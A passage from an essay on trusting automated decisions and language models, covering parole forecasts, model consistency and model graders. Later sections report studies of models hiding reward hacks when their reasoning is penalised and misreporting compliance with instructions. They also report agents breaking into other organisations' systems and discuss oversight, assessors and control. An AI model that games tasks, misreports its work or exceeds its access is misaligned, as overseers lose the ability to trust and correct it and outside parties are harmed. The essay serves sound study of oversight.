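The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Huq does not want machines to make decisions with an ethical element. But he saw this as a technical limit, and he wrote before language models could argue about ethics at length. Susienka's objection would still apply however well a model argued.

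### Who may give up the protection

Susienka would let people choose an AI judge. Someone whose group has suffered years of biased sentencing might reasonably choose one. European law also allows an automated decision when the person explicitly consents to it.

The reasons for the protection affect who can waive it. Daniel could decline an explanation meant to help him plan, but he could not waive Lazar's requirement, because other citizens have their own interest in knowing how the state uses its power.

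Choice also means little if the alternatives are unequal. A prisoner who can have the program's answer today or a panel's in eight months is under pressure to accept the program's. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for arrangements in which well-off people keep human service while others get automated approximations of it. If human decisions cost more, the poor will be the ones who waive them. A waiver is therefore convincing only if the human route is about as quick and cheap.

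Another difficulty is that letting prisoners try both routes releases more of the dangerous ones. Suppose the program misjudges 5% of dangerous prisoners and 5% of harmless ones, and a panel misjudges 10% of each. If every prisoner whom the program refuses may then go to a panel, and their mistakes are independent, the share of dangerous prisoners who get out is 5% + (95% × 10%) = 14.5%. The share of harmless prisoners who stay in falls to 5% × 10% = 0.5%. The second chance helps prisoners but harms their future victims, who have no say in the choice. Huq raises this concern when he warns that undeserving applicants will appeal as well as deserving ones.

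### Four decisions compared

Susienka's argument is meant for grave decisions, and the other arguments also apply more strongly in some cases than in others. The verdicts in this table are matters of judgment.

| | Must a person own the individual decision? | What reasons does the person need? | What would proper consideration involve? | What should the public be able to examine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
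| **A camera's line call in tennis** | No | A picture of where the ball landed | Working cameras | The system's error rate |
| **A lottery for scarce treatment** | No, but someone must own the choice to hold it | Why there was a lottery and who could enter | Checking who is eligible, then ignoring everything else | The entry rules and the draw |
| **A credit limit** | Probably not | Which data counted and what would raise the limit | A correct file, with the applicant's corrections | Whether the lending rules are lawful and fair |
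| **A prison term** | Yes | Grounds he can appeal against | Hearing his own account | The law and how courts apply it |

In tennis, getting the call right is nearly all that matters, so a correct call doesn't wrong a player just because a camera made it. Players can still fairly expect the organisers to answer for the cameras. In 2025, Wimbledon's first year without line judges, staff accidentally switched off part of the camera system during a match, and the system missed a ball that was out. The umpire had the players replay the point, and the organisers apologised.

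The lottery is a harder case for Susienka. Suppose forty patients equally need a drug and a hospital has enough for ten. A draw may decide who lives without anyone weighing one patient's life against another's. Yet it seems at least as respectful as a doctor who considers all forty and picks her favourites. Susienka could reply that the doctors bear the weight of the decision by choosing to hold a draw and by telling the losers in person. This seems right, but Susienka would then have to accept that people can sometimes take responsibility for a procedure instead of each result, even when lives are at stake.

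A prison sentence differs from the draw because it passes judgment on someone. The losing patients have done nothing wrong, and losing does not imply otherwise. A community uses a sentence to tell a man how seriously it condemns what he did, and it is hard to see how a program could condemn anyone. Evidence about groups is also less suitable here. If a court convicts a man of rioting because nine in ten of the people on the street took part, it would have convicted him even if he had stayed out of it. Huq accepts that such evidence is a poor basis for assigning responsibility for past acts, though he thinks it can be adequate for predictions.

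The decision to refuse Daniel release falls between the draw and the sentence. It is mainly a forecast, but it also keeps him locked up for something he has not yet done.

### Owning each decision or the whole system

If a person must be responsible for each decision, a signature will not be enough. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) reports that Nevada planned to use AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each draft. If the referee disagreed and revised the draft, the department would investigate the discrepancy. The department may only want to improve the program, but the prospect of an investigation gives a hurried referee a reason to agree with the draft. Susienka doubts that this kind of human sign-off is enough to protect dignity.

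A judge owns a parole decision only if she can overrule the parole program. Otherwise she is only announcing the program's decision. But a judge with that power may sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and somebody will stay in prison or get hurt as a result. Choosing a better judge can't remove this conflict, because the program is more accurate than any judge.

It becomes less severe if people divide the work. The program could forecast how likely Daniel is to attack someone. Legislators would decide how much risk justifies keeping a person in prison, and defend that figure in public. They would also have to say what they mean by fairness because, as Huq notes, studies of bail programs show that the common measures of wrongful detention generally can't all be equal across groups. A judge would hear Daniel, correct his file, explain the result and decide whether the law allows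 the prison to hold him. She would leave the forecast alone unless she found an error in the facts behind it.

Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, favours something similar. He concludes that the European right has failed in all its aims, including dignity, and wants people involved "before, after, and above the loop". Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, would supplement system-wide rules with an individual right to challenge a decision. The individual right matters because a regulator who studies averages will not notice that Daniel's file describes another man's fight.

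For a credit limit, it seems enough that people answer for the system and correct individual errors. The same may be true of the forecast in a parole case, provided somebody with real power hears the prisoner. A criminal sentence needs more, because a judge who didn't decide what a defendant deserved can't sincerely tell him that he deserved it.

### Reliable but wrong to use

A system can be reliable enough to trust and still be wrong to use. For example, it would be wrong for a government to install listening devices in every bedroom, even if they never mistook an innocent remark for a crime. Similarly, Daniel could accept that the program's forecast was better than any person's and still object that nobody heard him.

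The moral claim can therefore be true even if the evidential claim is false, and more tests would not answer Daniel's objection. The objection also gives no reason to doubt the tests, just as a patient who thinks a doctor should have told her the diagnosis in person has no less reason to believe it.

The objection does affect trust in the institution. Daniel relies on the program to forecast well, but he may trust the prison service to treat him as it should, which includes giving him a hearing if it owes him one. If the service skips the hearing because the program is so accurate, that gives him reason to distrust the service but not to doubt the forecast.

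## Trust in large language models

Daniel's parole program only forecasts whether he will attack someone. A large language model could make that forecast, explain it to him, reply to his objections and email the refusal to the prison governor.

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on ratings of its answers, which turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Many developers also connect the model to tools, so that some of its output works as a command to search the web, edit a file or send a payment.

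The earlier accounts of trust fit language models badly. Unlike a credit score, a language model can produce the sentence "I have checked this carefully" when it has checked nothing. Nobody can list all its tasks in advance, so it is hard to say which past cases would show that it will handle the next one well, or which function would give it the obligations that Simion and Kelp look for. A model with tools can also do harm before anyone reads its output.

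People use language models to find information, judge work and carry out tasks as agents. Evidence that supports trusting a model for one use may not support trusting it for another. A model that answers history questions accurately might still give the same history essay different grades on different days.

### Statements nobody vouches for

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. It tells her to talk to a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can make the tablets less effective. If a pharmacist had told her that ibuprofen could do this and been wrong, she would have had someone to blame.

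The philosopher Richard Moran argued in 2005 that being told something gives a listener a different kind of reason to believe it than evidence does. A photograph of a wet street is evidence of rain whatever the photographer intended. A friend who tells you it is raining takes responsibility for its being true and invites you to rely on her, and Moran thinks her assurance is part of your reason for believing her. If he is right, a chatbot cannot give testimony in the full sense, because it cannot take responsibility for anything.

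This conclusion removes one kind of reason for believing the chatbot, but leaves the kind we have for believing a thermometer. Jennifer Lackey goes further in *Learning from Words* (2008), arguing that testimony depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, not on her commitment to them. Lackey describes a teacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution accurately because she thinks she should teach what the evidence supports. Her pupils learn from her that modern humans evolved from earlier species, although she doesn't believe it.

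The example shows that knowledge can come from a speaker who does not believe what she says, but not that it can come from one who has no responsibilities. The teacher is careful out of duty to her pupils, and her school could dismiss her if she weren't. A defender of Moran could say that the teacher still vouches for the lesson in her professional role.

In 2024 Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without regard for its truth. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, objects that this verdict discards a distinction people need. Only some of a model's answers contain what a reader needs to check them, however the model produces them. He cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. People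 got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

If a chatbot gives a woman a link to the official leaflet for her tablets, she can read any warnings there and rely on the leaflet's publisher, who is accountable for them. Someone may also be accountable for what the chatbot itself says, as the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* held that the airline was. When a model writes a computer-checked proof, nobody needs to vouch for it. Most answers are of none of these kinds, and almost her only reason to trust them is how often the model is right.

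### Right once and right every time

The best models answer simple questions correctly almost every time, but they are noticeably less dependable when they must be right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both in 18 models. They wrote 544 elementary questions in 136 groups of four, varying only details such as names, layout or the order of clauses within each group. One question asked how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them.

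Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row, for 16 correct answers. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but got all 16 right in 85.8% of groups on average. The table includes two of those five and three weaker models.

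| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

A model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61) if it made its mistakes at random. The leading models do better because many of their mistakes recur on the same question. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and asking again does not expose these mistakes. The other half came from questions that a model got right only sometimes, where asking again can expose the mistake.

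Asking a similar question doesn't help much either. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group of four similar questions, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right every time. A bank that tests a model on one loan application therefore learns less than it might expect about how the model will treat an almost identical one.

Every question had made at least one model fail while the researchers were writing the test, so the figures probably overstate how often models fail on everyday questions. People did no better. Individual volunteers correctly answered 90.8% of a sample made up of one question from each group, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three out of four volunteers solved.

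But different things are hard for people and models. Volunteers had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and little trouble with counting objects or reading text in pictures, where the models were weakest. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all the models' wrong answers. Someone who decides what to check based on what she finds difficult will therefore check the wrong things. We can usually assume that an accountant who handles complicated tax law can count receipts, but we can't safely make the same inference about a language model.

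A model could make up for this by indicating when it is unsure. When Anthropic's models failed, they expressed doubt or offered alternative answers in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right. If Anthropic's models also hedge on 39% of their correct answers, the hedging does not help users distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

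How much consistency matters depends on the use. Someone who asks a model one question about her tablets needs the answer to be right. A benefits office that uses a model to process thousands of similar claims also needs it to treat similar cases the same way. A claimant who loses her benefit because of the order of the sentences in her letter has been treated unjustly, even if the model is accurate on average.

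### Models as judges

Developers now use language models to grade the work of other models, because there is too much of it for people to read. Kelly and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each of the 58,752 answers in their test with the correct one and mark it right or wrong. They then had another company's model, Claude Fable 5.2, re-examine the answers marked wrong. It flagged about 3% of them, or about 0.3% of all the answers, as possibly right or at least defensible.

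This is a good result for a grader with an answer key. But the check covered only the answers that Gemini had marked wrong, so it could not reveal wrong answers that Gemini had marked right.

The researchers also used models for a task that requires more judgment. Claude Fable 5.2 read an example of each of 1,492 failures and assigned it a cause, such as miscounting objects. Gemini 4 Carbon then did the same independently. They chose the same cause 84% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often use a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

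kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa here was 0.81, which implies that the judges would have agreed about 16% of the time by chance. They differed more over details, with one classing 40% of the failures as near misses and the other 32%.

The agreement between the two judges is strong evidence that they are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because they could agree and both be wrong. People spot-checked the labels but did not validate them. The test also gives some reason to expect shared mistakes, since different companies' models often failed on the same question within a group. The judge was also one of the models under test. A school that used one model to mark essays and another to hear appeals would face the same problem, so a pupil whose appeal failed could not assume she had received an independent second opinion.

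Researchers can run some consistency checks without an answer key. For example, they can ask a model which of two essays is better, then ask again with the essays in the opposite order. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, gave the same verdict in both orders in only about 65% of cases. Today's models are far more capable, but a pupil still needs someone to have run this test on the model that marks her work.

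Having a model mark the same essay several times can reduce random errors. If the model reaches the right verdict 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority verdict of five runs is right about 99% of the time. Repetition does not correct an error that the model makes on every run. A model that always marks down essays in a regional dialect will pass every test of consistency, and finding the fault takes an examiner with an independent standard or a pupil who has someone to complain to.

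### Written reasoning and reports of conduct

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This reasoning is better in one respect than the explanation a bank might produce with LIME, because it comes before the answer and can influence it. Whether the reasoning reveals what the model did depends partly on how developers trained the model.

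In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting credit for a task without doing it properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

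Anyone who had judged the training by the written reasoning alone would have overestimated how much the model had improved. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had similarly reported in 2025 that when they deliberately penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it often went on cheating without mentioning it. O'Neill found the same weakness in school rankings. Written reasoning is useful evidence as long as developers don't reward a model for making it look good. Outsiders can't tell from the reasoning whether developers have done so, and therefore depend on the company to describe its training honestly.

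People who use a model at work more often see its report of what it did than the actions themselves. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether such reports are true. In a typical task, an auditor tells a model to open fifty files one at a time without using a script. The model says it will read each file individually, then summarises all fifty with a single command.

In 60 sessions under ordinary conditions, ten for each of six models, no model followed the prescribed method, although Claude Sonnet 4 had agreed to follow it in all ten of its sessions. Compliance with other instructions about method was 97% for keeping an audit trail but only 4% for masking personal data. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance with the prescribed method rose from 0% to 75%.

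Nine people who saw only the models' text identified none of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. Other language models acting as auditors caught 40% of cases on average and 60% at best.

Shin argues that this limit is mathematical and that no future reader could do better from text alone. The argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. It implies that if a reader learns about the model's actions only through its text, her verdict can't contain more information about those actions than the text does. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish how much information the text contains. Nobody could tell whether a model had complied if it wrote exactly the same words either way, but a careful reader might be able to if the wording differed even slightly, and the models that acted as auditors apparently did find something.

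The models in the experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not describe current models. Shin's remedy would be sensible either way. The software that carries out a model's commands can log them automatically, without the model writing any of the log. An auditor who needs to know whether the model opened fifty files should therefore read the log rather than the model's summary, just as a court examining Horizon needed Fujitsu's error log more than the Post Office's assurances.

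### What an agent's operator needs to know

A log records what an agent did but not whether it had a good reason. Suppose an agent has to merge two programmers' conflicting versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. Lumbroso points out that this report could be a true account or just something written to get approval, and a reader can't tell which from the wording. He would require the agent to record a reason that could have led to a different choice. For example, the agent might record that it kept the newer version because the older one called a service that no longer exists. A reviewer can check whether the service exists. She can also give the agent a similar conflict in which the service is still running and see whether it keeps the older version.

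The test shows whether the stated reason predicts what the agent does, which is mostly what an operator needs, but not what the model really computed. Lumbroso's main examples are his own projects, which he offers as illustrations, not as proof that the method works. But the idea addresses a problem with agents that supervise other agents. If each supervisor passes on only an approval, a person at the top has to trust every supervisor below her. If the reasons are recorded, she can examine them herself or send them to someone who understands them.

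The operator also needs evidence about what the agent can do. DeBardeleben argues that any claim to trust a system should depend on how much the system can change and how hard the change is to undo. Good answers in a test may be enough to justify trust in an assistant that only summarises logs. If an agent can alter files and start new jobs, the operator needs evidence of how it behaves when it cannot finish its task by permitted means.

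Long tasks also require much greater reliability. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a task of 10,000 steps.

In July 2026, an agent in an internal OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI published a notice on 21 July, and Hugging Face published a technical timeline six days later. According to DeBardeleben, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agent took over several days.

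DeBardeleben denies that the case is a responsibility gap, even though nobody directed those actions one by one. He also thinks it misleading to say the agent "went rogue". It was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it, and people at OpenAI had chosen the task and the safeguards. This seems right, and it makes the incident a much easier case than the hospital's blood-thinner program. OpenAI could not have predicted each step, but it knew it was testing a powerful agent and that outsiders could suffer if the precautions failed.

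OpenAI answered for the incident insofar as it acknowledged it publicly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and published its findings in August. On 30 September, METR's president testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). An outside expert can tell senators what happened but can't justify OpenAI's decisions or bear their consequences.

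Hugging Face had never chosen to rely on the agent. An operator who asks only whether an agent does its task well therefore overlooks the people it may affect while doing it.

Anthropic found similar cases among its own tests, though *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes them as less severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test records and in July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a fourth, which Anthropic found in August in records its staff were compiling for METR. It then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. It says it notified everyone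 affected.

The fourth incident is good evidence for the value of outside scrutiny. Preparing records for METR led the company to look where it had not looked before, so METR did not have to find anything itself. The later search is more reassuring because it was so wide, but it relied on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by others, so the earlier doubts about models as judges apply to it.

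### Assessors inside the companies

A customer of an AI company can't search its test records or repeat its experiments. Her best evidence about whether the models are dangerous may come from outsiders to whom the company gives access. How far she can rely on their conclusions depends on what they saw and what they were free to publish.

In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, that any severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour would probably have been discovered, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic rated the risk as low,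 up from "very low" in its previous report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

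When METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's previous report in May, it similarly agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. Because the assessors agreed largely for their own reasons, their agreement does not show that Anthropic can reliably determine whether its models are safe.

The October review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or cut any part. It cut nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. A veto weakens favourable reviews more than critical ones, because a company can use it to suppress criticism, leaving readers with praise whether or not the company deserves it.

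Newer arrangements give some assessors more. The table draws on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | METR's October review | METR staff now inside Anthropic | Assessors inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Three METR staff | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
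| **What they can see** | The internal risk report | Much of what an employee can | Material within a scope agreed for each |
| **What the company can do to their reports** | Veto them or cut any part | Require narrow cuts, but not veto them | Remove confidential information and ask for delays |

Even without a veto, a company can cut much of the evidence from an outside assessment. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that the cuts had affected the evidence for them. This helps because readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed.

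Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this comparison is misleading, because a bank cannot send its examiners away and a regulator can act on what they find, whereas Anthropic could withdraw any power METR has over it. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

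Accountability can support trust by giving companies a reason to take care and by providing evidence, and these objections affect the two differently. METR can't fine anyone or stop a release, so it gives a company a reason to take care only if bad publicity would hurt the company or a government might act on the findings. In Bovens's terms, METR can ask questions and pass judgment, but it depends on others to impose consequences. It is stronger as a source of evidence, because it has published conclusions that its hosts can't have welcomed, which makes its approval more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for instance, again agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

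The worry that assessors are too close to the companies is harder to remove. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR because he believes that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. His inside knowledge of the systems makes him a more useful assessor, but he will be assessing former colleagues. A government could require companies by law to give assessors access, pay the assessors itself and forbid them to work for the companies for some years afterwards. These measures would address much of what Gyges objects to, but they would not increase the number of people who understand the models.

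### When to loosen control

Anthropic has also set out how Claude should treat human oversight in a document called Claude's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The company asks Claude not to undermine people's legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems during the present stage of development, and to put this ahead of its wider ethical judgment. Claude may object openly and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape control.

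Anthropic asks Claude not to resist human oversight because training is imperfect, and a model might have bad values without anyone knowing, including the model itself. Claude's constitution allows that Claude might sometimes be right to think that resisting would do good. But people would not have Claude's evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have. Trust in a model with excellent values would be well-grounded from the start, but people would not be justified in letting it act without oversight until they could tell it apart from a model that only seemed to have those values.

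If people collect such evidence, the case for close oversight should weaken. Checking an agent's actions takes time and money, and reviewers sometimes block good actions or, through automation bias, approve bad ones. Suppose a check costs €2 and catches half of all harmful actions. If a harmful action costs €1,000 to fix, checking pays for itself only while more than 0.4% of actions are harmful, because 0.4% × ½ × €1,000 = €2. By the 3/*n* rule, 750 actions without harm would be enough to justify stopping. If a harmful action would do €1 million of damage, the threshold falls to 0.0004%, and stopping would require 750,000 actions without harm.

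The argument therefore supports loosening control over one type of action at a time. An operator might soon let an agent correct spelling in a draft without approval, but still require approval for large payments years later. This agrees with DeBardeleben's view and resembles how employers treat new staff.

The comparison with staff fails in some ways. An employee who becomes senior is still the same person, whereas developers replace their models every few months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists sudden changes in behaviour between smaller and larger models among the limits of its argument. The report also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, more tests of the same kind will lengthen its record without providing better evidence of how it will behave in use.

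METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic raises a further difficulty. If today's models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, their clean record is weak evidence of how more capable models would behave. As models become more capable, this reason for their safety weakens, even though the record gets longer.

A developer saves money when its agents need less supervision, but any resulting harm may fall on another company, such as Hugging Face. The people who judge whether the evidence justifies giving a model more freedom should therefore include some who gain nothing from that decision.

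An operator who loosens control too early can usually tighten it again, unless the agent has been given the means to prevent this. Anthropic recognises this limit in Claude's constitution, where it says it expects to let Claude do more on its own as trust grows, but wants to avoid, for now, giving any AI high-stakes power that people could not take back.
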